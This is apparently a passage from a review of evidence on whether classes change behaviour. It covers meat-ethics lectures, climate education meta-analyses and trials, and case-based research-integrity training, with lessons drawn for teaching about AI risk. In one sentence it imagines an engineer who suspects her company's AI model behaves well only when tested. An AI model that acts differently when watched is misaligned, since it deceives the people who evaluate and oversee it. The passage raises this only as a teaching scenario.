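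But Schwitzgebel and colleagues drew a different conclusion when they described the first year of the same data, published in 2020. They wrote that meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the taught students' purchases just after the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. It is odd for an effect to disappear in the first year and still be present in the third.

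Much of the conflict comes from measuring the change differently. Schwitzgebel and colleagues described the taught students' own purchases. Jalil and colleagues subtracted the comparison group's change from the taught group's and adjusted for the student, the date and the time of day.

This calculation still gives a fall if the taught students return to their old level while the comparison group starts buying more meat. The averages that Jalil and colleagues publish suggest that something like this happened. Among the 145 students in both groups who bought meals in all three years, about 62 percent of meals contained meat before the talk and about 63 percent in the third year. Yet the estimated effect that year was a fall of 9.7 points. Since the groups moved so far apart without lowering the overall figure, the comparison students were almost certainly buying more meat than before. The talk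 may have worked partly by keeping students from buying more meat as they went through college. That is a real effect, but it does not mean that the taught students' own purchases fell by 9.7 points.

The effect also seems to grow from year to year, partly because some students left.

| Fall in meat relative to the comparison group (percentage points) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
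| All students still buying meals | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Students who bought meals in all three years | 7.5 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The 15 students in their final year showed no response to the talk, and most of them would have graduated before the second year began. Among students who stayed, the effect was steadier. A fall of 7.5 points in the first year is still hard to reconcile with a complete return to earlier levels, so part of the conflict remains. The three-year analysis deserves more weight because it has more data and a randomised comparison. But with only ten classes, one unusual class could change the result, and even before the talk, the taught students bought meat in 59 percent of meals, compared with 66 percent for the others.

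### Larger effects in smaller trials

The newest trials found larger effects, but their designs were much weaker. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, showed people in Edinburgh a video of about 40 minutes and gave them a voucher for a local café. Of the 22 who saw a video on the environmental harms of animal farming and used the voucher, 16 chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with five of the 17 who saw a video on renewable energy.

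Hankins and colleagues showed 102 students in Cambridge a video and then asked them to choose a meal for a free formal dinner. About 20 percent of those who saw a video on the environmental or ethical problems with animal farming chose the plant-based meal, and none of the 20 in the comparison group did. The researchers showed the same video to all participants from a college instead of assigning students at random, and did not ask what the students normally ate. The comparison group may have included no vegetarians, which would explain much of the difference.

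Both studies recorded a single meal, and it is easy to choose a cheese toastie once, shortly after a film about farming. The Edinburgh volunteers had also signed up to watch a video on sustainability. Hankins and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and the charity that made the videos about animal farming paid for the research, though it had no part in the analysis. The results agree with those of the Californian trials but add little to them.

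### The average of 41 studies

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis by Green, Smith and Mathur that combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the treatment began. Each trial needed at least 25 people per group or, if it randomised whole classes, at least ten classes. They found 41 such studies, which tested 112 ways of persuading people to eat less meat and other animal products.

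The average effect size was 0.07, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.12. The original researchers found no statistically significant effect in 95 of the 112 tests, although many of the studies were too small to detect a modest one. Another 22 studies that narrowly missed the entry requirements averaged 0.20, which suggests that looser methods produce larger effects. Persuading people to cut down on only red and processed meat seemed easier, with an average effect of 0.25, but some of them may have switched to chicken.

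The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two reviewers to examine the paper. The first, who is anonymous, praises the statistics but objects that Green and colleagues relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of searching the standard databases (*Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, 2025). The second, Matthew Jané, is harsher, and objects to the exclusion of small studies, the use of only one outcome from each study, the amount of guesswork in the effect sizes, and the lack of a serious check for bias (*Evaluation 2*, 2025).

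Jané also criticises Green and colleagues for entering an effect of 0.01 when a study reported a non-significant result without enough detail to calculate its size. This pulls the average towards zero if the true effects were larger. David Reinstein (2025) reports in *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* that Green replied that the literature contains tens of thousands of papers, and that strict entry requirements deal with much of the bias. Reinstein, who helps run The Unjournal, thinks the criticisms could affect whether to conclude that the effects are small or that the evidence is too weak to tell.

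Correcting these problems seems unlikely to reveal a large average effect, since even the looser studies averaged only 0.20. The classroom trials are also closer to the meta-analysis than they look, because their results are in percentage points and the meta-analysis uses effect sizes. When about half of all purchases contain meat, the standard deviation for a single purchase is about 50 percentage points. The first Riverside trial found a fall of 6.6 points relative to the comparison group, an effect size of about 0.13 (6.6 / 50). The Occidental result converts to about 0.12 and the second Riverside trial to about 0.20. These conversions are rough, because dividing by the spread between students instead of between purchases would give larger figures. But the effects are small by the usual standards of education research.

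The remaining gap probably has several causes. The meta-analysis includes leaflets, canteen signs and short videos, which people can ignore more easily than a 50-minute class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also chose a topic on which they expected Californian students to be open to change. Elsewhere, direct persuasion can have the opposite effect. Green reports that rigorous trials published by animal charities found a small average increase in consumption.

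Weaker designs may also explain some of the gap. In the trials described in *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, a documentary substantially raised people's intentions to eat less meat and other animal products but did not change how much they ate. The researchers concluded that flaws in method had probably inflated some earlier results. Still, Green, whose analysis includes the Occidental trial, says he would probably recommend its talk immediately if it could be offered widely.

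### Intuition and changed views

None of the purchase trials shows what in the class changed students' minds. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, studied this question in a semester-long ethics course at Princeton. They surveyed 137 students taking the course and 62 who were not, at the start and end of term. Students rated how acceptable they found controversial acts such as eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. For each rating, they also reported how much they had relied on intuition or emotion, how much on deliberation, and how confident they were.

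On the 12 issues the course covered, its students' views moved 0.26 points further on a seven-point scale than the comparison group's. Relative to that group, they also came to rely less on intuition and more on deliberation. Changing views was associated with relying less on intuition, but not with deliberating more. Students who deliberated more did become more confident in their views. Views changed most among students who relied heavily on intuition at the start and hardly at all by the end.

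Oktar and colleagues suggest that a good argument makes people doubt a gut reaction they had never questioned. That is plausible, but the study shows only a correlation, and students who had changed their minds might describe their old view as mere intuition. The researchers also asked half the ethics students to reflect each week on how intuition can mislead, which made little detectable difference. Warning students about their intuitions may therefore not be enough to produce the change.

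All these measures were self-reported. Oktar and colleagues cite the first Riverside trial as evidence that moral judgments correspond closely to behaviour, but the correlations in that trial were weak. A semester of moral philosophy may change many of students' views without much effect on what they eat.

### When a lesson reaches conduct

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because a class on it had a good chance of changing what students do. Most philosophers who write on the subject agree that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so students who find the arguments convincing should all move in the same direction. Students who resolve to eat less meat also face the choice at every meal and can easily recall the lesson in front of a menu, whereas those who resolve to be kinder or more honest have to work out when the resolution applies and can usually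 find an excuse.

Choosing a meal without meat was also easy. At Occidental, every food station offered a vegetarian or vegan main course, so students needed nobody's permission and lost little by trying one. If they forgot one day, they could try again the next. Repetition may also explain why the effect lasted, since a daily choice can become a habit.

The charity classes asked more of students. Singer's essay asks readers to give up hundreds of dollars' worth of luxuries. Afterwards, students who had read it were less likely than students who had studied meat to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries, an effect size of 0.25 in the opposite direction to the essay's argument. They may have resented the argument, or it may have made them realise how much they would have to give up. Nobody tracked their donations, so their actual giving could have risen or fallen.

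Even a lesson that changes students' conduct on one topic, such as factory farming, may not make them better at thinking about others. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* quotes researchers who tested whether philosophy students acquire a general method for judging difficult cases. They found changes only in particular areas of philosophy, and not on every case within those areas.

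AI risk gives students few everyday choices like what to buy for lunch. General students might write to a politician, change how they vote or reconsider a career, but they rarely have occasion to do these things, and the effects are hard to see. Experts also disagree about AI risk, so good arguments could move students in opposite directions. The closest equivalents to choosing a vegetarian meal are small habits, such as checking what a chatbot says before relying on it or not sharing confidential documents with a chatbot. The meat trials give some reason to expect that a single class could encourage these habits.

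These results give much less reason to expect that a class would help a student engineer who suspects her company's model behaves well only when tested. She has to notice the problem without a reminder like a menu, and she may face it only once. She could lose a reference by speaking up, and her manager could still release the model.

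## Climate courses: knowledge, concern and action

The meat trials tested one session on one habit, whereas climate courses often run for months, and their teachers hope to change what students know, how much they care and how they live. Educators have long worried about a "knowledge-behaviour gap", in which people learn more about climate change without changing their behaviour. *Systematic review of the effects of climate change education*, which covers 146 articles on schoolchildren and the people around them, describes this gap as a major area of debate.

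### Large gains in knowledge, few measurements of action

*The effect of school science education on students' climate literacy* (Chen, Ren and Yang, 2026) combined 33 studies with a total of 8,044 students, from primary school to university. The average effect size was 1.08 for knowledge and 0.88 for attitudes, such as concern and a sense of responsibility. For action it was 0.34, but the plausible range ran from −0.63 to 1.32, so the teaching could have made students less active or changed their actions more than their knowledge.

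The range is so wide because only three of the 60 results concerned action, and those came from two studies with 135 students between them. Of the rest, 46 concerned knowledge and 11 attitudes. Teachers can test knowledge on the last day of a unit, but measuring action requires tracking what students do at home over years. Chen and colleagues read their result as support for the common view that knowledge is easy to improve and action is hard to bring about, but three results are too few to support or refute that view.

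The gains in knowledge are probably smaller than they look. Chen and colleagues accepted before-and-after studies with no comparison group, and students tend to score higher on a test they have already seen. In such a study, an effect of 1.08 means that students scored much higher than they did before the lessons, but it doesn't measure their gain relative to similar students who had no climate lessons.

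The underlying data also included a result from chemistry lessons in Nigeria with an effect size of 16.39, which no ordinary lesson could produce. Chen and colleagues removed it but kept three other results from the same study. Their finding that chemistry lessons work best, with an average effect of 1.94 compared with 0.65 for general science, is based on only five results, including those three.

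Neither teaching method nor course length explained why some courses worked better than others. The comparison of methods covered only whether lessons used digital technology, and the average effect was 1.01 either way. Courses shorter than a month had an average effect of 0.70, courses of one to six months 1.69, and longer courses 1.02. These differences fell just short of statistical significance, but length may still matter, since its effect could be hard to detect in 33 very different studies.

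Two broader meta-analyses found a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of climate change education* (Aeschbach, Schwichow and Rieß, 2025) covered only climate lessons in primary and secondary schools. *Does environmental education benefit environmental outcomes in children and adolescents?* (van de Wetering et al., 2022) covered all kinds of environmental education, with 176,007 participants in 43 countries.

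| Meta-analysis | Studies | Knowledge | Attitudes | Action or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 33 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.34 (could be zero) |
| Aeschbach and colleagues | 53 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Van de Wetering and colleagues | 169 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The two larger analyses found statistically significant effects on behaviour, which is some evidence against a complete gap between knowledge and action. But most of the behaviour in Van de Wetering and colleagues' analysis was self-reported, and Aeschbach and colleagues counted intended behaviour as behaviour. Van de Wetering and colleagues also found a smaller effect on intentions (0.26) than on behaviour (0.41). People rarely do more than they intend, so students may have overstated what they did.

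The analyses offer little guidance on how to teach. Van de Wetering and colleagues found that none of students' age, educational approach or study design explained the differences between results. The result for study design suggests that before-and-after designs may not inflate the results by much. Aeschbach and colleagues found that attitudes depended partly on the length of the course and on who taught it. According to NAAEE's *Interventions promoting pro-environmental behaviors in children*, a summary of a 2024 meta-analysis, younger children changed their behaviour more than older ones.

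Few researchers check whether these gains last. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which students still knew more four weeks after a four-hour course, and another in which students' understanding of human-caused climate change held steady for six months after a 90-minute lesson. In *Measuring climate knowledge*, Lubej, Petraš and Kirbiš (2025) reviewed 92 studies and found only two that followed people over time. The studies measured knowledge with between two and 81 questions, and a minority asked people how much they thought they knew.

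### A year-long course in San José

*The role of climate change education on individual lifetime carbon emissions* (Cordero, Centeno and Todd, 2020) reports the longest follow-up of a climate course, a survey of graduates at least five years after they had taken a year-long course at San José State University in California. Three teachers from different departments taught each class of 80 to 120 students about climate science, ways to cut emissions, and how to communicate about both.

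The course asked students to connect the subject to their own lives. They wrote a paper explaining to people in their future profession why climate change mattered to that field. They calculated their own carbon footprint, planned how to cut it by 10 percent and followed the plan for a week. They also spent several days playing national delegates in a simulated United Nations climate negotiation.

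The largest assignment was a community action project that ran through both semesters. Teams designed a way to reduce emissions in a community of their choice and then carried it out, for example by planting a neighbourhood garden, teaching climate lessons in a school or running a campaign for local businesses. Judges from local government and industry gave prizes to the best teams.

More than 500 students took the course between 2007 and 2012, and 104 of them answered the survey, in which Cordero and colleagues asked which of their current habits they credited to the course. Of these, 95 percent said it had led them to recycle more often, 86 percent to switch to efficient light bulbs and 80 percent to choose food at least occasionally for its lower emissions. Fewer had made expensive or inconvenient changes. About 31 percent had bought a more efficient car, 26 percent cycled for transport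 and 4 percent had installed solar panels.

The researchers then used an online carbon calculator to estimate the emissions from these habits. By this estimate, the average graduate's choices cut emissions by 3.54 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The average Californian's emissions had fallen by 0.68 tons over roughly the same period, so Cordero and colleagues credited the course with the remaining 2.86 tons, about 11 percent of an average Californian's emissions. Most of the popular changes reduced emissions only slightly. Efficient cars accounted for 18 percent of the total cut, although fewer than a third of graduates had bought one, while recycling accounted for 11 percent.

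This would be a remarkable result for one course, but the estimate is fragile because about four-fifths of the students did not respond, and those the course had changed were probably more likely to reply. If the nonrespondents had changed no more than the average Californian, the average cut across everyone who took the course would be about 0.6 tons (104 × 2.86 / 500). That assumption is pessimistic, and the true figure is probably between 0.6 and 2.86 tons.

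The calculator also overestimated cuts in waste. It treated each of four habits as a 25 percent cut in household waste, so a graduate who reported recycling more, composting, donating goods and buying products with less packaging counted as producing no waste. Waste reductions made up a third of the total cut.

The lack of a matched comparison group is a deeper problem. The average Californian is a poor comparison for a graduate who chose a course called "Global Climate Change". Cordero and colleagues reply that many students enrolled because the course earned three extra units of credit. When the university removed the bonus in 2014, students came from a much narrower range of subjects. This shows that many earlier students had reasons to enrol other than an interest in climate change, but nobody surveyed them before the course, so their starting habits are unknown.

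Social pressure may have affected both what students did and what they told the researchers. One graduate said she felt uneasy about owning an SUV while taking the course, hid it from her teachers and later bought a hybrid. Another, a manager at Walmart, said the course led her to work on reducing waste in her store. These accounts suggest that a long course can influence people's work, but they come from five graduates in two discussion groups.

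Cordero and colleagues extrapolated their result to the whole world, estimating that a programme growing to 38 million secondary students by 2050 could prevent 18.8 billion tons of emissions. That would put education among the top 15 of 80 climate solutions on a well-known list. The calculation assumes that each student would cut 2.86 tons every year. A survey of 104 Californian graduates does not support that assumption for teenagers around the world.

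### The same questions before the course

*Effects of Climate Solutions Education on Youth Climate Change Beliefs* (2025) evaluates "Bending the Curve", a University of California course on climate solutions, from technology to governance. Over 10 to 15 weeks, students watch recorded lectures at home and use class time for discussion. In the first and last weeks, 374 students, nearly all in San Diego, answered questions adapted from the San José survey, which allows a comparison between the start and end of the course.

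Their beliefs became more hopeful. The share who thought people would succeed in reducing global warming rose from 5 to 16 percent, and the share who thought people could reduce it but would not change their behaviour fell from 29 to 14 percent. The share who rejected the idea that one person's actions make no difference rose from 58 to 70 percent. Students also reported more often buying products with less packaging and choosing lower-emission food, but their transport habits did not detectably change.

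The same calculator gave a cut in emissions of 0.3 tons a year per student, or 1.4 percent, about a tenth of the San José figure. The shorter course and younger group probably explain part of the difference, since few of these students were about to choose a car. But the first survey suggests another reason. Before the teaching could have had an effect, 90 percent of the San Diego students already said they were recycling more often. With only a survey afterwards, as in San José, researchers could have mistaken a habit that nearly everyone already had for an effect of the course.

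Even the 0.3 tons may be too high, because the course was optional, there was no comparison group, and all the actions were self-reported. The share of students reporting solar panels fell from 21 to 19.5 percent over the term. Few students can have removed their panels, so some must have answered inconsistently.

These problems make it hard to accept the claim from the University of Wisconsin–Madison that there is no gap between knowledge and action. *Education as Mitigation* (Verbeten, 2023) describes a survey of students from a climate change course and an introductory weather course. Most students from both said they had changed their behaviour to limit climate change, and 93 percent of the climate students said they had become more civically engaged on the issue. But the climate course counts towards a sustainability certificate, so it attracts students who already care. Most of the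 weather students reported changes too, so the survey may mainly show that students like to describe themselves as green.

Keen students can also make a course look less effective than it is. *Climate change and health* compares students who signed up for an elective on climate change at the medical faculty in Ulm, Germany, with students who did not. The environmental awareness of those who signed up hardly changed, and the researchers suggest this may be because it was already high when they arrived.

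### A workshop with random timing

A randomised trial in France avoided most of these problems. In *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026) studied a three-hour workshop called 2tonnes, which was compulsory for 1,845 students at ten universities. It is named after the goal of cutting emissions to two tons per person a year by 2050. Students calculated their carbon footprints in advance, then played eight rounds of a simulation, making some decisions alone and others as a group acting as the government. After each round they saw how much their choices had cut emissions.

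Because everyone had to attend, the researchers could not withhold the workshop from a control group. Instead, they randomised the timing of the survey. Students in 82 workshops answered just before the session, and students in 85 others answered just after it.

Support for policies that require sacrifice was about 7 points higher among students surveyed afterwards. In the group surveyed beforehand, 34 percent supported a tax that would double the price of beef, 55 percent a ban on short flights, and 36 percent a meat-free university canteen. The increase was similar for each policy. The effect size was 0.16, well below the averages for attitudes in the meta-analyses but larger than the effect of most brief climate messages. However, students may have been trying to please the facilitator they had just spent three hours with.

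The workshop changed what students wanted governments and universities to do, but it did not make them more generous themselves. Bradley and colleagues entered willing students in a lottery for €100 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a climate charity if they won. Those who had finished the workshop offered €2.55 less on average than those who had not started it, a difference that could be due to chance. The students may have thought their chances of winning were too low for the question to matter. By contrast, the talk at Occidental College on meat and climate change did affect purchases.

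Six weeks later, support for the beef tax was 20 to 22 points higher than before the workshop, and support for the meat-free canteen was 13 to 19 points higher. This apparent tripling of the effect is unreliable, because only 18 percent of students answered the second survey, and they were more left-wing and ate less red meat than the rest. The students in the original comparison group had also taken the workshop by then, so there was no longer a group to compare against.

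### An extra year of school

The best evidence on effects over decades concerns schooling in general. *Human Capital and Climate Change* (Angrist, Winseck and colleagues, 2024) uses 41 changes in school-leaving laws across 20 European countries. In 1963, for example, Italy raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. Children born slightly too early for the new law could still leave at 11, while younger ones had to stay, whatever their family background or interest in the future. The paper estimates the effect of the extra schooling by comparing such age groups and allowing for the general rise in education.

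One more year of school raised the share of people with pro-climate beliefs by 1.9 percentage points and the share with pro-climate behaviour by 3.0 points. People answered as adults, often decades after leaving school, so these effects had lasted. But the behaviour was again self-reported, and one of its three questions asked only how much people had thought about climate change before the day of the survey. The extra schooling did not consist of climate lessons, and it may also have worked through better jobs or higher incomes. The estimates apply to people who would have left school early if the law had let them.

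Views on policy changed less, by 0.8 points on average. People with more schooling were more likely to support subsidies for renewable energy (2.1 points) but no more likely to support higher taxes on fossil fuels. The average effect on voting for green parties was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though close to 5 points in Austria and Germany. General education seems to make people more concerned about climate change but not more willing to accept the costs of addressing it. The French workshop did raise support for a costly tax, perhaps because it taught students what such policies achieve.

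### Distress and hope

Some critics worry that teaching young people about a global threat will only frighten them. Education Week (2025) reported that the Trump administration cancelled $4 million of climate research funding at Princeton University, some of it for work with schools, and said the research caused "climate anxiety" in young people.

The evaluations offer little support for this fear. After Bending the Curve, students' scores for stress, wellbeing and resilience did not change significantly, although the share who expected climate change to harm them personally "a great deal" rose from 33 to 43 percent. In the French trial, students who had finished the workshop were 8 points more likely to choose a positive emotion, such as hope or motivation, when asked how they felt about climate change. *Reducing Climate Change Denial and Increasing Support for Climate* (2025) reports that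 university students felt less negative about climate change at a delayed test after a short intervention.

Concern can therefore rise without a matching rise in distress. But these courses spent much of their time on solutions, and a course made up mainly of warnings could have a different effect. The stress and wellbeing questions were also general, and could have missed students who slept badly after a particular lecture. Bending the Curve did not make students feel better either. The paper reports that a separate University of California course did improve mental health, but that course included mindfulness training and group projects.

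Teachers of AI risk may find it harder than climate teachers to leave students hopeful. Climate teachers can point to solar panels and other measures that already work, while researchers still disagree about how to align highly capable AI systems. Hope can also be misplaced. Bending the Curve tripled the share of students who thought humanity would succeed, and it is not obvious that the students who became optimistic were right.

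### Knowledge and political division

Teaching may also affect people differently depending on their politics. In 2012 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues published a survey of about 1,500 American adults that contradicted the idea that people dismiss climate change because they know too little science. Among people with egalitarian, community-minded values, those who knew more science and were better with numbers worried more about climate change, but among people with hierarchical, individualist values, those with more knowledge and skill worried slightly less. The two groups were furthest apart at the highest levels of knowledge. Kahan argues that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but a large effect on how friends and colleagues see that person, and that skilled reasoners are better at finding arguments for their own side.

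One reply is that general science knowledge is the wrong thing to measure. In a 2016 study of six countries, Jing Shi and colleagues found that people who knew more about the *causes* of climate change were more concerned about it, even after allowing for their values. Knowledge of the physical details was not linked to concern in the same way. Both studies were surveys, so neither can show the effect of teaching the subject.

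The French trial gives only rough evidence on whether the workshop's effect varied with students' politics. Students who felt closest to right-wing or centre-right parties seemed to respond less than others did. The difference was statistically significant only for the meat-free canteen, where it was 11 points, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 or 10 points or more. A course can therefore raise average support for a policy while widening the political gap. Bradley and colleagues found no sign that distrust of the government or a fondness for meat and flights weakened the effect.

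Kahan's explanation implies that people respond to who is speaking as well as to the facts. This fits the focus groups in which warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives. If an AI risk course is taught by people from one political camp, some students could dismiss it before hearing the argument. Bradley and colleagues themselves say that education cannot bridge deep ideological divides.

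### Features with evidence and features without

Advice on climate teaching tends to recommend local relevance, action projects and helping students feel they can make a difference. UC San Diego's *Climate Solutions Education* calls for teaching rooted in communities and warns that passive learning can paralyse students. This advice is plausible, but it comes from the university behind the course *Bending the Curve*, and the evaluation of that course did not compare it with a more passive one.

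The evidence for making climate lessons locally relevant is mostly indirect. The French development agency AFD reports that examples from students' everyday lives and outdoor field trips encourage action, while alarmist messages and overly competitive activities undermine it. But the French trial gives some reason for doubt. Bradley and colleagues had predicted that the workshop would work partly by making climate change feel closer to students' lives, but this feeling explained almost none of the workshop's effect.

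The San José course is the best-known example of a climate course with an action project. Most of the five graduates in the discussion groups called the community project the most memorable part, but no comparison group took the course without it. *Wirksamkeit von Umweltbildung* (Nachbauer, 2024), a review of five meta-analyses, lists action-based learning, goal setting and personal commitments among the features that improved results. Such lists usually come from comparing programmes that also differ in their teachers, students and tests. Van de Wetering and colleagues, who had the largest set of studies, could not explain differences in results by educational approach.

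The course feature with the strongest evidence is a sense that action works. In the French trial, students' belief that the policies would be effective accounted for nearly all of the rise in support for the beef tax and the flight ban. This is not a direct test, because the researchers randomised the workshop, not the belief, and students may have come to like a policy first and then decided that it would work. To test a feature properly, researchers would have to teach the same course with and without it and randomly assign who gets which version. The French trial tested its workshop only as a whole, and neither Californian course had a comparison group.

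## Practising decisions on cases: research integrity and medical ethics

Climate educators have rarely tested one way of teaching against another. Teachers of research ethics have more comparisons to draw on, partly because American institutions have long required training in the subject. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2021) traces the requirement to serious cases of misconduct. In response, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, and other bodies made training compulsory for grant holders in the early 1990s. The courses cover topics such as who counts as an author, how to look after data, and how to treat the people and animals in a study.

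Researchers' hard decisions are more like the student engineer's decision about the suspicious logs than like choosing lunch, because they come up rarely and the right choice may mean losing a publication or a job. Many teachers therefore use case-based training, in which students work through realistic decisions with a method for reaching them.

### How a trainee works through a case

One well-documented version is a two-day course from the University of Oklahoma, which Mumford and Antes describe in *Current Issues and Directions in Ethics Instruction for Scientists and Engineers*. They call the approach "sensemaking" because a researcher in an unclear situation first has to work out what kind of problem it is, and goals, emotions and past experience all affect the answer.

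The course takes about 16 hours. Beforehand, trainees read research guidelines and answer questions on four cases. On the first day the group goes over the solutions, which shows trainees where their answers were weak and where the rules give no answer. They then predict how they would behave in a dilemma and watch a film about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a man in charge told them to. Next they learn seven strategies for thinking through a problem and try them on the "Baltimore affair", a long dispute over the data in a paper co-written by the Nobel laureate David Baltimore.

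An invented case shows how the strategies work. Lena, a postdoctoral researcher, is trying to weaken an animal virus so that it can serve as a vaccine. One altered strain turns out to be stronger and makes vaccinated animals ill. Her supervisor wants to submit a paper with the full methods to a journal within a month.

Lena starts with the circumstances: what caused the problem, who is involved and which rules apply. She got the result by accident, but she would be publishing the method deliberately. The people involved include her co-authors, the university's biosafety committee and the farmers who rely on the existing vaccine. She then works out the short-term and long-term consequences of each option. Publishing in full would warn vaccine makers, but it would also show anyone who wanted to defeat the vaccine how to do it, and she could never take it back. Saying nothing would keep the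 method private but leave vaccine makers unaware of the weakness.

Next she considers how others would see the problem. A vaccine maker would want to know the result quickly, while a public health official might ask who needs the exact method. Then she examines her own motives and feelings. She is applying for jobs, so she has a motive to publish. She has also been telling herself that another laboratory will find the same thing anyway, which is convenient and may be false. She is excited and afraid of being beaten to publication, and both feelings are reasons to wait a day before deciding. The last strategy is to seek help from outside the laboratory. She decides to tell the biosafety committee and the animal health authority at once, and to hold the paper until they have advised her on the methods.

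Good feedback addresses Lena's reasoning as well as her choice. Another trainee might also hold back the paper but not consider that vaccine makers need a warning, and the instructor should point this out. The instructor can then change the facts, as the Oklahoma course does on its second day with "plot twists" in the Baltimore case. For example, the instructor could ask whether Lena still achieves anything by holding back her method if another laboratory has just posted a similar one online.

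A new case tests transfer, the ability to use the method on a problem that looks different. For example, a chemist might receive a request for the full list of compounds that a drug project rejected as too poisonous. This case involves no virus or vaccine, but the same questions apply. At Oklahoma, trainees take a test of realistic research problems before the course and a parallel test afterwards. For each problem, they choose the two best of eight plausible responses.

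### The same test after ordinary courses

Mumford and Antes report results for 59 graduate students in the social, biological and health sciences who took the two-day course. They also report scores on the same kind of test for 53 people who took ordinary research ethics courses at several universities. Those courses were compulsory and lasted a semester, and most of the instructors were senior academics with experience of teaching ethics.

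| Change in score from before to after (effect size) | Two-day Oklahoma course | Ordinary semester courses |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about data management | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Decisions about running a study | 1.46 | 0.05 |
| Decisions about professional practice | 0.61 | −0.21 |
| Decisions about business matters | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Anticipating consequences | 0.77 | −0.28 |
| Questioning one's own judgement | 1.27 | 0.99 |
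| Considering others' perspectives | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Seeking help | 0.84 | −1.79 |

On the ordinary courses, three of the four changes in decisions were too small to distinguish from chance, and decisions about business matters got worse. The instructors on those courses used cases too, so cases alone do not explain the Oklahoma gains. The difference may come from teaching a method, practising it repeatedly and going back over the answers.

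That conclusion is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of course, and neither group was compared with untaught students. Mumford and Antes also worked on the course, the test and the evaluation, so the course may have prepared trainees unusually well for that test. When 29 engineers, computer scientists and meteorologists took the Oklahoma course, their decisions improved but they became less likely to seek help (−0.65).

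The gains seem to last. *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists* (Mumford, Connelly and colleagues, 2008) reports on 59 doctoral students, probably the same group, who had kept their improvement at a follow-up. But the Oklahoma test, like the Defining Issues Test, does not measure whether trainees would notice a problem or act on it.

### Averages across many courses

In 2009 Alison Antes and six colleagues published a meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences. Mumford and Antes report that its average effect size was 0.42, across 26 results from 3,041 people, and describe the overall effectiveness as low to marginal.

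Watts and colleagues followed with a larger meta-analysis in 2017. Katsarov and colleagues report its results by outcome, and they vary widely.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antes and colleagues, 2009 | Tests of moral development | 0.36 | 17 |
| Antes and colleagues, 2009 | Analysis of ethical problems | 0.61 | 9 |
| Watts and colleagues, 2017 | Knowledge | 0.78 | 27 |
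| Watts and colleagues, 2017 | Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 47 |
| Watts and colleagues, 2017 | Moral judgement | 0.25 | 13 |

As in climate education, knowledge is the easiest thing to improve. *Ethics Instruction Increases Graduate Students' Responsible Conduct of Research Knowledge* (2009) studied one group of 48 graduate students in health subjects who took a semester-long ethics course. Their knowledge of proper research practice improved, but their scores on a standard test of moral judgement did not rise significantly.

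Combining different outcomes in one average can mislead a teacher who is planning a course. In the 2017 meta-analysis, courses shorter than eight hours had an average effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that short courses may look more effective because their evaluators often tested knowledge, which rises quickly, while evaluators of long courses tested judgement, which takes years to develop.

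Antes and colleagues also compared courses by their features. Courses that taught strategies for making decisions averaged 0.52, and those that didn't averaged 0.22. Courses that covered common errors of reasoning averaged 0.57, against 0.33 for the rest. The difference was largest for participation, where courses with a great deal of student interaction averaged 0.63 and those with hardly any averaged 0.05. Each average comes from 13 results or fewer, and a teacher who runs a lively course may do many other things well, so we can't tell from these figures how much any one feature adds.

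In the research on meat, studies with looser methods found larger effects, which suggests that bias inflated the results. The studies here show the opposite pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. The weakest averaged an effect of 0.16 and the strongest 0.65, but only four results fall in the strongest group.

### Rules, discussion and decisions

Researchers sorted 330 ethics programmes by content, teaching methods and activities, and found eight common approaches. Training in how professionals reach decisions had an average effect of 0.50. Two other common approaches had smaller effects, averaging 0.37 for training that mainly taught people to follow norms and 0.31 for general discussion of ethical issues.

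Training in the specific rules of a trainee's own field was still useful, averaging 0.46, nearly as much as decision training. A psychologist who learns exactly when she must get a participant's consent can apply the rule the same week, but if she is only told to respect others, she has to work out what that requires. The gap between the best and worst of these four approaches is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

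Katsarov and colleagues give a more precise account of when rules help, because they analysed 75 results from 30 studies and looked at each kind of learning separately. Discussing and applying ethical standards improved knowledge, but courses that improved other outcomes, such as noticing and judging problems, tended to leave the standards out. Katsarov's team had expected standards to have a weaker effect on judgement, partly because people with a clear rule can defer to it and stop thinking.

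Katsarov and colleagues also found that working through cases is less effective when students stay detached. The best courses involved students emotionally and made them think about how they would handle a problem themselves. Courses built on intellectual deliberation, which many teachers regard as the best approach, did significantly worse. In Lena's case, these results suggest asking each student what they would say to her supervisor, rather than having the class debate whether scientists should ever publish dangerous methods.

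A newer study of students in four European countries, *Academic integrity across educational levels*, supports the same conclusion. Practical training generally did better than training dedicated to academic integrity. The paper attributes this to practical training being closer to students' everyday work.

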